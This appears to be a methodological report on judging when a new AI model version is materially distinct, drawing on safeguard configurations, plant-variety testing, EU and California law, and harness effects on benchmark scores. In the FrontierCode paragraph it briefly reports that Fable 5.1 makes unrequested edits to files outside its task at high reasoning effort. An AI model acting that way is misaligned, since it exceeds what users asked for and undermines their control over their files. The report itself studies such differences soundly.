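# Testing whether a new AI model is materially distinct from its predecessors

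## What is compared when two models are compared

A large language model is a computer program that generates text a small piece at a time, working out at each step which pieces are likely to come next. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI release new versions every few weeks. Some are newly trained models, while others are existing models with different settings, and the version number doesn't reliably show which. A hospital that checked one version before its staff used it needs to know whether the check still holds for the next, and a regulator whose rules apply to new models needs to know when a new model has arrived. To test for material distinctness, testers measure whether a version differs from its predecessor, the earlier version they compare it with, by enough to change a decision.

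### Weights, sampling and settings

The behaviour of a language model rests on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts until the program predicts text well. One fixed set of trained weights is a checkpoint. To produce a response, the program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights to compute a score for every token that could come next. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

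p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first token has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2, although the weights are the same in all three cases.

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt form the output distribution for that prompt. A model may rarely repeat an answer exactly. For example, if each of the 100 tokens in an answer had a probability of 90%, that exact answer would come up about 3 times in 100,000 attempts. Two differently worded answers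 to the same question are therefore no sign that a model has changed. Comparing two models means comparing their output distributions using only samples from each.

Developers often make a new checkpoint by fine-tuning an old one, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. They can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that modifies their effect.

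The configuration is everything around the weights that affects the output. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort (how much working the model generates before it answers), any tools, the safeguards, the numerical precision and the serving software. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from its surroundings according to whether a component consists of trained parameters. On that test, the model includes the weights, any adapter and the architecture needed to run them, but not the system prompt, the temperature or any database that the system searches. Filters that screen inputs or outputs are harder to classify, because some are plain rules and others are trained. The paper's definition is meant to help allocate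 legal responsibility. For comparing versions, it is more practical to count every safeguard filter as configuration, because a provider can add or remove one without changing the main model's weights.

### Why a name does not settle identity

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them, describes them as two configurations of one new model, "sharing identical model weights". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.1, but only participants in the company's trusted access programs can use Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

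Anthropic nonetheless reported different scores under the two names on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks: 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, each with a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about √(1.6² + 2²) ≈ 2.6 points, so the gap of 5.1 points is about two standard errors, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The safeguards are a plausible cause, since the benchmark includes computational biology and Fable 5.1 blocks some work in biology. The weights changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, yet the score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose only from 80% to 81.2%. A change of safeguards may therefore sometimes move a score more than a change of weights does.

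One name can also cover several checkpoints. When a safeguard in Fable 5 blocks a query, a different and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, supplies the response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the frequency at less than 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.1 Anthropic tested a similar arrangement, with Opus 4.8 taking over after cybersecurity blocks and Opus 5 after blocks related to biology or AI research, and found minor regressions on several measures of behaviour. Even "Mythos 5.1" has more than one meaning in the *System Card*. In the description of the evaluations it is the model with no safeguards, but in the test of the fallback arrangement it runs with every safety classifier except those for cybersecurity. Many providers add a further complication by offering an alias, a name that they can point at a different dated snapshot whenever they like.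 (Anthropic uses "snapshot" in another sense, for states of the model saved during training.)

Changing a setting such as reasoning effort can reverse the result of a comparison, so a claim that one model is better than another is incomplete without the settings used. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software engineering tasks, Fable 5.1 scores slightly above Fable 5 at low and medium reasoning effort and below it at every higher level. Anthropic traced the reversal to small, unrequested edits that Fable 5.1 makes at high effort to files outside the task. The benchmark's graders count these edits as failures.

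Testers compare particular checkpoints in particular configurations. Those who want to learn about the weights use the same configuration for both versions. Those who want to know what customers will experience compare the two versions as the provider serves them, including safeguards and fallbacks. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a result from one does not carry over to the other.

### Distinctness, consistency and stability

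A finding that a new version is materially distinct is reliable only if the version is distinct, consistent and stable. It is distinct if it differs from its predecessor by more than either version varies from run to run. It is consistent to the extent that it behaves the same way when testers repeat the same test, and stable to the extent that its tested traits persist over time and through later updates.

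Whether a difference between two models is evidence of a change depends on how consistently each model behaves. Suppose a version declines 12% of borderline medical questions on one run and 15% on the next. A successor's rate of 14% is then no evidence of change. If both versions had stayed within half a point of their averages over ten runs, 14% against an average of 12% would be good evidence. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which other models probe the new one in about 4,100 investigations, already includes something close to a consistency score, a rating of how similar the behaviour is across re-runs of the same or similar scenarios.

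Stability also matters because, if the provider changes the model a week after the test, the finding applies to a version customers can no longer use.

### How plant offices test for a similar trio

Government offices have long examined new plant varieties against nearly the same requirements. A breeder who wants exclusive rights to a variety must show that it is distinct, uniform and stable under the rules of the intergovernmental International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV). UPOV's *General Introduction to the Examination of Distinctness, Uniformity and Stability* (2002) defines a variety as distinct if examiners can clearly distinguish it from every other commonly known variety, uniform if its plants are sufficiently alike in the relevant characteristics, and stable if those characteristics remain unchanged after repeated propagation. A difference counts towards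 distinctness only if it is clear and consistent, and one way to establish consistency is to observe the difference on two independent occasions. UPOV's *Growing Trial Examination Guidance for Protecting New Plant Varieties* explains that the office may run the growing trial itself, delegate it to a research institute or supervise a trial that the applicant runs.

The United Kingdom's *Field Pea and Pea DUS protocol* (2026) is a worked example, and "DUS" in its title abbreviates the three requirements. The breeder sends in seed. Staff at the test centre in Edinburgh give each variety a code and sow it by hand in randomised plots. Every replicate includes the candidate and the existing varieties most similar to it. Staff record each variety's characteristics from about six weeks after sowing until harvest, and normally repeat the trial in a second growing cycle. For characteristics they measure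 or count, such as stem length, the candidate must differ from those similar varieties at the 2% significance level in an analysis that combines the cycles.

Uniformity also has a numerical limit of 8 off-types, or plants visibly untrue to type, among 440. This limit is based on a 1% tolerance. A variety with exactly 1% off-types would average 4.4 among 440 plants and would have 8 or fewer about 96% of the time. For stability, the centre stores part of the original seed as the definitive stock. When that stock runs low or deteriorates, staff grow the replacement seed next to it and compare the two before accepting the replacement.

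This report proposes applying the scheme to language models by analogy, which has no official status with UPOV. The analogy is closest in how it deals with outside influences. Under UPOV's rules, a characteristic must result from the plant's genes, so if disease or a chemical treatment might distort a trial, examiners have to eliminate it, expose all the varieties to it equally or disregard the characteristics it affects. Testers of language models have much the same options when a configuration might distort a comparison of weights.

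The comparison with plant varieties is looser in other respects. Uniformity concerns differences between plants, whereas consistency concerns differences between repeated responses from the same weights, and some of that variation is deliberate. Computers copy weights exactly, so instability comes from changes providers make rather than from propagation. Plant testers can go back to stored seed, but outside testers can return to an old model only if the developer keeps it available or publishes its weights.

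### Change, material change and descent

People who ask whether a model is "really new" may want to know whether anything changed, whether the change is material (large enough, on a trait that matters, to alter a stated decision), or whether one model descends from the other.

A regular customer at a bakery notices that the sourdough has a darker crust. She can pick out the new loaf every time she is shown it beside an old one, so the bread has changed. She keeps buying it, so the change is not material to her. She cannot tell from the loaf whether the baker still uses the same starter, the live culture that passes from one batch to the next, and would have to ask. Whether a change is material depends on the customer, since a trace of sesame that nobody can taste is material to someone with an allergy.

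Whether Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are materially distinct also depends on the user. Their weights are identical, so neither descends from the other, but their safeguards block different requests. That difference is material to a security researcher but probably not to someone who drafts letters.

Plant regulators have a separate test or concept for each of the three questions. The examination for distinctness deals only with change. UPOV states that a characteristic need not have any commercial value, so a variety can qualify as distinct by the shape of its leaves. A second examination, mandatory in the European Union, assesses the variety's value for cultivation and use, which covers whether it is useful to farmers.

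*Plant Variety Protection* (Yu and Chung, 2021), a review of the system, describes a third concept, the "essentially derived" variety, which concerns descent. A breeder can cross an established variety with another line, then repeatedly cross the offspring back to the established variety. Each backcross halves the other line's expected share of the genes, so after six backcrosses the established variety's expected share is 1 − (1/2)⁷, or just over 99%. The result may be distinct in one valuable trait, such as resistance to a herbicide, and still inherit almost all its genes from the established variety. A fine-tuned model can be related to its original checkpoint in a similar way, so evidence that two models differ cannot settle whether one was derived from the other.

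More sensitive instruments make the second question harder to avoid. DNA markers can separate varieties that look the same in the field, and Yu and Chung say that using them in these examinations raises the question "how different is different?" They describe a study of 322 closely related soybean varieties in which researchers suggested 96% genetic similarity as a possible threshold for distinctness. As long as traits remain the ultimate test, varieties more alike than that would still count as distinct if their visible or physiological traits differed. The difficulty is greater with language models, because a tester with enough samples can detect almost any difference between two output distributions, however trivial. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how large a difference must be to matter, and legislators make that decision in their own way when they define a "new" or "modified"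 model.

### The order of the procedure

The steps below for comparing language models combine existing methods from statistics, model evaluation and regulation. They have no official standing, unlike the examination for new plant varieties.

1. Choose the traits that bear on the decision and set a margin for each, the largest difference that will count as immaterial. This comes before any results, since a margin chosen afterwards can produce whichever verdict the tester prefers.
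2. Fix the settings, so that both versions run in a known configuration.
3. Measure the run-to-run variation of each version separately.
4. Test whether the versions differ by more than that variation, and compare the size of any difference with the margin.
5. Describe what changed, including differences that nobody thought to look for at the start.
6. Check the lineage, using the developer's records where they exist.
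7. Monitor the version, to confirm that what the provider serves is still what the testers examined.
8. Decide, and record the verdict together with the configuration, the dates and the margins on which it depends.

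## Decide what difference would be material

Testers need to name the decision their results will inform before they choose what to measure, because a difference that matters for one decision may not matter for another. Suppose a new version of a model marks essays two points higher than its predecessor. The change is serious for a university that uses the model to compare this year's students with last year's, but not for a hospital that never uses it for marking.

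Legislators and regulators have already named several of these decisions, including who must document a model and when a system needs a new assessment. They have not adopted a common measure of change, so the same update can count as a new model under one rule but not another.

### Modified general-purpose models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A provider has to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. If the model presents "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, the provider also has to evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Many companies fine-tune and sell a model that somebody else developed, but the Act does not specify when such a company becomes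 a provider itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill that gap. A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model without being its original developer or acting for that developer. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission also gives a simpler, indicative criterion, under which a modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Training compute is the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) performed during training. For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

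A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a fixed limit instead:

- If the original model presents systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
- For any other general-purpose model, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model in the example would normally fall into the higher category. A modifier who cannot learn or estimate that model's compute faces a limit one-sixth as high as one who can. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, the Commission asks for estimates of compute within a 30% margin of error. A modification estimated at 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore exceed the limit of 2 × 10²⁵.

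None of this applies to the original developer. The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on a very large body of data. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer used half the original compute for further training and released the result under a new name, the Commission would still consider it the same model, whereas an outside company that did identical work would become the provider of a new one.

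The asymmetry makes sense because the Commission is deciding who is responsible for a model, and the original developer already is. For as long as the model exists, the developer must keep the documentation current and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. A finding that the model is legally "the same" therefore does not excuse it from testing a new version. The outside company has no such duties until a rule assigns them, and even then it usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used to make them. But if the original model presented systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties as well.

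The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the limit at present and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it. According to the Commission's FAQ, enforcement includes fines from 2 August 2026.

Some law firm pages still repeat figures from the consultation draft. Orrick's comparison shows that the draft set the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, and left open the possibility that a developer's own modifications could create a new model.

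### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the EU authorities have assessed as adequate. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), uses the comparison between models for a different decision, which is whether a developer may skip some of the work for a new model because it resembles one that has already passed.

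The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires developers who sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to Wikipedia's article on the code, a developer can claim an exemption if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Whether a model is similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Developers of models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" also don't have to publish certain summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework for companies, which includes a section on whether a new model is materially distinct from its predecessors.

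The words "or safer" make the comparison one-sided. A new model that is much less able to help with a cyberattack differs from its predecessor, but the difference does not count against it. Here the developer also has to demonstrate similarity, whereas under the guidelines on modifiers somebody has to point to a significant change before new duties arise. A small test that found no difference would be poor evidence of similarity.

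### High-risk systems and "substantial modification"

The AI Act has a separate regime for high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people at borders or decide who gets access to essential services. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight and several other matters. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, sets out the definition. A change made after the system reaches the market is a substantial modification if both of these conditions hold:

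1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the result counts as a new AI system. Its wording is somewhat broader than the definition's because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance, not only those that do. It gives a change of operating system as an example. A cautious provider would reassess the system in either case.

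This definition doesn't depend on how much compute a change uses. A day of fine-tuning could be a substantial modification, while a month of retraining might not be if the provider had planned it and assessed it at the start. The change doesn't have to involve the weights either. If a provider rewrites the system prompt of a tool for sorting job applications so that it also recommends dismissals, the provider has changed the tool's intended purpose without any training.

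Because the rule focuses on systems, the boundary between a model and the rest of its system is legally important. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene materials. The court found them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the behaviour. Testing the model's weights alone would have missed the effect of those components.

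European product law used the idea of substantial modification before the AI Act did. Ferrario notes that under the Machinery Regulation, a substantial modification is an unplanned change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, it is a change that affects either the product's intended purpose or its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. Both laws define material change by its effect on a particular kind of protection.

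### California's rule and the developers' own thresholds

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that the model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

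The statute does not appear to define "substantially modified". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists definitions for "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and other terms, but not this one. Instead, the bill requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report.

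A frontier developer above the revenue limit will publish fewer reports if it sets a strict criterion for substantial modification, but it must publish that criterion in its framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers below the limit must also report on substantially modified versions, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what criterion they use.

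California already had a law with this kind of trigger before SB 53. The official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describes an existing requirement that developers post documentation about training data whenever they make a generative AI system, or "a substantial modification" to one, available to Californians. One update could therefore raise two similarly worded questions, one about catastrophic risk and the other about data.

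Large developers had set thresholds for themselves before the law required it, often in terms of "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 set the threshold at a doubling of effective compute. Both companies have since replaced those documents, so testers should take the criterion for a current release from the framework in force on the release date.

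### Training compute as a proxy for change

Compute is attractive to regulators because developers plan and reserve it before a large training run begins, so the Commission can ask for notice of a powerful model before training ends. It is also easy to estimate, because doing so doesn't require evaluating the finished model. Compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects the size of both the model and its training data. This is also why the Commission made the limit for modifiers relative. Training on the same additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would have treated the two unequally.

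The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Small fine-tunes can change a model's behaviour considerably while using far less compute than the limit of a third of the original. When a modifier trains all of a model's weights further, a third of the compute corresponds to about a third as many training examples. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so the limit for such a model would be about 5 trillion. A company that fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens to strip out its safeguards would use 500,000 times less data than that.

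Caputo's main objection is that compute thresholds suited a period when developers made models more capable chiefly by enlarging the pre-training run, and could use "scaling laws" to predict performance roughly from the inputs. Reasoning models weaken that relationship because they also gain from working longer on each answer. Caputo argues that a threshold based on training compute may miss this source of capability unless regulators interpret its wording very broadly. He was writing in early 2025, when reports suggested that pre-training was running into limits, though others disputed this. His objection holds either way, because an operator can change what a model can do by raising its reasoning effort, which uses no training compute.

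Other criteria appear in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which compares more than a dozen that policymakers could use to decide which modifiers of AI models to regulate. The criteria that describe the change itself or its result apply equally well to a developer's own updates.

| Criterion | When the developer knows it | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
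| Compute used for the change | Before | Easy to measure; tends to catch the best-resourced developers | Misses cheap but risky changes; a developer can stop just below the limit |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Before | Easy to measure; more informative than the type of change alone | Misses small harmful datasets and every change other than fine-tuning |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Before | Targets subjects that are more likely to increase some risks | The line between weapons-related and ordinary biology is hard to draw |
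| Type of change, such as altered safety features | Before | Easy to measure; a fairly good guide to some risks | Ignores the extent of the change; new techniques may escape it |
| Gain in capability | Only afterwards | Likely to be a good guide to some risks | Requires an evaluation of the modified model |
| Rise in the cost of running the model | Only afterwards | Likely to be a good guide to some risks | Relevant only to some changes, such as longer reasoning |
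| Compute-equivalent gain | Only afterwards | Reduces improvements in capability to one number | Difficult to measure and interpret |

The compute-equivalent gain is the extra training compute the original model would have needed to match the modified one on a benchmark. It converts a measured result into the unit the thresholds use, but it lacks the simplicity that made compute appealing.

The table shows a trade-off between early warning and accuracy. Developers can check most of the easy criteria before they do any work, but those criteria don't predict the outcome well. A gain in capability is much closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can measure it until the modified model exists. The type of change is a partial exception, because a developer knows in advance whether it will alter the safety training, and such a change is by itself a good reason to test.

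A sensible approach is to use the early criteria only to decide how much testing an update needs, and then use the test results to decide whether the difference is material. Other industries use similar stages. According to Williams and colleagues, a manufacturer in the EU or the UK can make a minor change to a licensed drug and notify the regulator, but it needs approval for a major change that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. For aircraft, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or operational characteristics. Larger changes need a supplemental certificate, and a sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new certificate. The aviation rule is a particularly useful template because it defines "minor" with a short list of traits.

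### Does a system keep its identity when its function stays the same?

Ferrario offers a more principled way to decide when an updated system is still the same one. He builds on an account of human-made objects by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who held that an object's identity depends on what people designed it to do and on the setting in which they use it. Two aircraft can be the same in this sense although they share no parts. Ferrario adapts the idea to AI with three components:

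- The **techno-function** is the task for which the system was designed, such as sorting emergency patients by priority.
- The **trustworthiness profile** is the set of requirements that the system must meet to function properly in its setting, for example on accuracy, fairness and explanation.
- The **trustworthiness level** is a single measure of how well the system meets those requirements at a given time.

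A system persists from one time to another if all three stay the same. Two systems that exist at the same time are identical if they match on all three.

Ferrario illustrates the criterion with a hospital system that gives incoming patients a high or low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its outputs. The provider says it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree. On Ferrario's account, the new constraints and explanations alter the trustworthiness profile, so it is no longer the same system unless the original documentation provided for such changes. The clinicians therefore have a reasonable argument even though accuracy, which most testers would check first, has barely changed.

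His other example concerns two systems for identifying passengers at airports. They have the same accuracy and passed the same tests, but system A is faster, and the vendor charges more for it. The authorities reply that speed makes no difference to passengers who are standing in a queue anyway. On his account, the two systems are different only if processing speed belongs to the trustworthiness profile. The account cannot settle the commercial dispute, but it shows that the parties disagree about whether speed belongs in that profile.

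The weakness is that requiring equal trustworthiness levels, taken literally, means almost every change creates a new system. If the level depends on accuracy, an update that moves accuracy from 91.2% to 91.3% replaces the old system with a new one. Even an unchanged language model could count as a new system, because it will score slightly differently on two runs of the same test.

Ferrario allows that a system may persist through a drop in accuracy if the function that computes the level is "robust" to it. For instance, the function could sort systems into broad grades, so that 91.2% and 91.3% both counted as "high". Someone would still have to decide which differences are material when designing the grades, and justify each boundary. A system just below a boundary can become "new" after a trivial improvement.

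Combining several requirements in one number can also hide a loss in one behind a gain in another. Suppose the level is the average of an accuracy score of 90 and a fairness score of 80, which is 85. If an update raises accuracy to 95 and lowers fairness to 75, the level is still 85. Unless the profile sets a minimum for fairness, the system keeps its identity even though a group of patients now receives noticeably worse treatment.

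Sameness within a tolerance also differs from identity as philosophers understand it, because it doesn't always carry over from one comparison to the next. If A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A must be the same thing as C. But with a margin of two points, five successive updates that each lower accuracy by one point would all pass when compared with the version before, even though the last version would be five points worse than the first. Regulators can catch this drift if they always compare a new version with the one they originally assessed. They are then judging whether the new version is close enough to the old for the original approval to hold, which is a more modest and more useful question than whether the two are identical.

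Ferrario's account is still useful for testing because it requires the parties to write down the function and the requirements before they argue about sameness, and because it shows that a change in the requirements can matter even when the scores stay the same. Writing down the function is harder for language models. Ferrario equates the techno-function with the intended purpose in the AI Act, and he acknowledges that this needs care for systems that use generative methods. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, but the hospital's use of it does, so the account fits a particular deployment much better than the model as a whole.

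### From a decision to traits and margins

Testers can start with the reasons for approving the old version. Williams and colleagues include among their criteria whether the conditions behind a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, still hold for the modified model. Testers can ask the same question about less formal approvals. If the approval relied on a claim about a behaviour, that behaviour belongs on the list of traits. Testers can leave out a trait if no result on it would change any part of the approval.

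Each trait then needs an equivalence margin, and each margin needs to be justified by consequences. For example, a hospital might use a model to draft 2,000 discharge summaries a month and have to decide whether to accept a new version. The figures are invented, but the hospital could obtain all of them without testing either version.

| Trait | Margin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a dosage error | 1 percentage point more | Pharmacists need 15 minutes to correct an error and have 5 spare hours a month, enough for 20 more errors |
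| Summaries that omit an allergy | 0.1 points more | No later check would catch the omission, and the head of patient safety accepts at most 2 more a month |
| Refusals to draft a summary | 1.5 points more | A doctor then needs 20 minutes to write it, and the doctors have 10 spare hours a month, enough for 30 more refusals |
| Writing style | None | The hospital would make the same decision whatever the style |

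All three margins are one-sided, because the hospital would welcome fewer errors. The university with the generous essay marker needs a margin in both directions, because even a version that marks more accurately would make this year's marks hard to compare with last year's. For legal decisions, the traits and margins also depend on the decision. A developer that claims its model is "similarly safe or safer" needs one-sided margins on traits related to risk. The provider of a high-risk system would take its traits from the requirements in the original conformity assessment, and its margins from how far each result can fall before the system no longer complies.

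Testers should state margins in units that reflect the consequence. A one-percentage-point rise in refusals, from 40% to 41%, would probably go unnoticed, but the same rise in omitted allergies, from 0.1% to 1.1%, would multiply them by eleven. Where a ratio describes the harm better than a difference, testers can set the margin as a ratio.

The margin should depend on how much a difference would harm patients, not on how much the model's scores vary from run to run or what the test costs. Run-to-run variation determines how many tests are needed to detect a difference, but not whether that difference would harm patients. A margin of 0.1 points needs far more test cases than a margin of 1 point, and a hospital that cannot afford them may want to widen the margin. It would do better to keep the margin and admit that its test cannot settle whether the difference is material, or to add a check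 on allergies so that omitting one does less harm. A working check would justify a wider margin.

The hospital should also decide in advance how to combine the results. Averaging over the traits would let a fall in refusals offset missing allergies, which is the same defect as in a single trustworthiness level. It is safer to accept the new version as equivalent only if it stays within the margin on every trait. The person responsible for each trait should also sign off its margin before anyone sees a score.

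## Fix the settings and measure run-to-run variation

Once the hospital has set its margins, it has to choose an older model to compare the new version with. If the provider has updated the model since the hospital approved it, a comparison with the version doctors use today could miss drift across several small updates.

### Which predecessors to include

A thorough comparison tests the new model against the last release, the last fully assessed release and the closest sibling, although one model may be more than one of these. Comparison with the last release shows what users will notice when they switch, while comparison with the last fully assessed release shows whether the existing approval is still valid. The closest sibling, such as a model with the same weights and different safeguards, helps testers trace a difference to its cause.

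Developers and evaluators already choose the reference model to suit the decision. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but judges its risk partly by comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model it had already assessed. METR concluded in its full assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later extended that conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it could do only because it had already assessed GPT-5 and found no risk-critical changes to the new model's architecture or training incentives.

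### Dated snapshots and withdrawn models

Testers should request each model by its dated snapshot name, because a provider can point an alias at a different model halfway through a test. Many researchers don't record the snapshot. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies and found that only 7 identified the tested model precisely. He chose the studies for variety, not at random, so the proportion doesn't describe the whole field. In the median study, the newest model tested was 281 days old when the results appeared. A hospital that wants to use a published score as its baseline may therefore be unable to identify the old model or run it again.

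Access to a model can also end with little warning. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch in June 2026 and, according to Iacono, restored it on 1 July. Testers should therefore run the old version while they can and save every prompt, response and setting.

If the provider has withdrawn the old model, testers can first ask whether the developer will run it for them. Otherwise they can compare the old model's stored responses with the new model's responses to the same prompts, as long as they grade both sets afresh with the same method. This limits the comparison to prompts the old model has already answered.

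Retesting a third model can show whether the test itself has changed since the old version was tested. Suppose an open-weight model on the testers' own computer scored 70% then and scores 73% now. Its weights are the same, so if the gap is larger than chance would explain, something in the test setup has probably changed. The testers should find the cause before they attribute a three-point gain to the new version. If only a published score for the old version survives, without the responses or settings, it is too weak a basis for a verdict.

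### The settings to hold fixed

Iacono proposes a list of facts that researchers should publish about any model they test. The same list, with a few additions, works as a list of what to hold fixed:

- the access route, region and dates of the test
- the system prompt and the wording of each task
- the temperature, other sampling settings and reasoning effort
- the tools, the sources the model can search and the way the software handles long conversations
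- the limits on time and on the length of responses
- the safeguards and any fallback model
- the number of repetitions, the scoring rule and the version of any automated judge

The access route is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* records an update to Fable 5's biology classifier on 6 August 2026. Anthropic applied it first to its own apps and platform, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry to follow. Until all of them had the update, two customers calling the same model through different companies could have different requests blocked.

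### When identical settings are the wrong comparison

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the program that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. It also controls what the model can see of its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

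| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The two most often quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. When both harnesses use maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. Changing the effort moves the score by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness but by about 3 points in the other, so testers who tried only one harness would misjudge how much effort matters in the other.

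TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a misleading comparison between two model versions. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol had run in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing the two models in the same harness reduces Astra's lead from 92 points to 55, which is still large.

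OpenAI had already objected to how the Standard harness tested the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its own products use them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound for anyone who uses those products. It is weaker for customers whose own software discards the reasoning, since their results will be closer to the lower score.

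Testers should use identical settings if they want to know how the models compare under the same conditions. If they want to know what users will gain by switching, they should run each version at the settings its users would choose. Testers with enough resources should do both. If the new version does better in one comparison and worse in the other, they should report both results, because an average of the two would not describe any actual user's experience.

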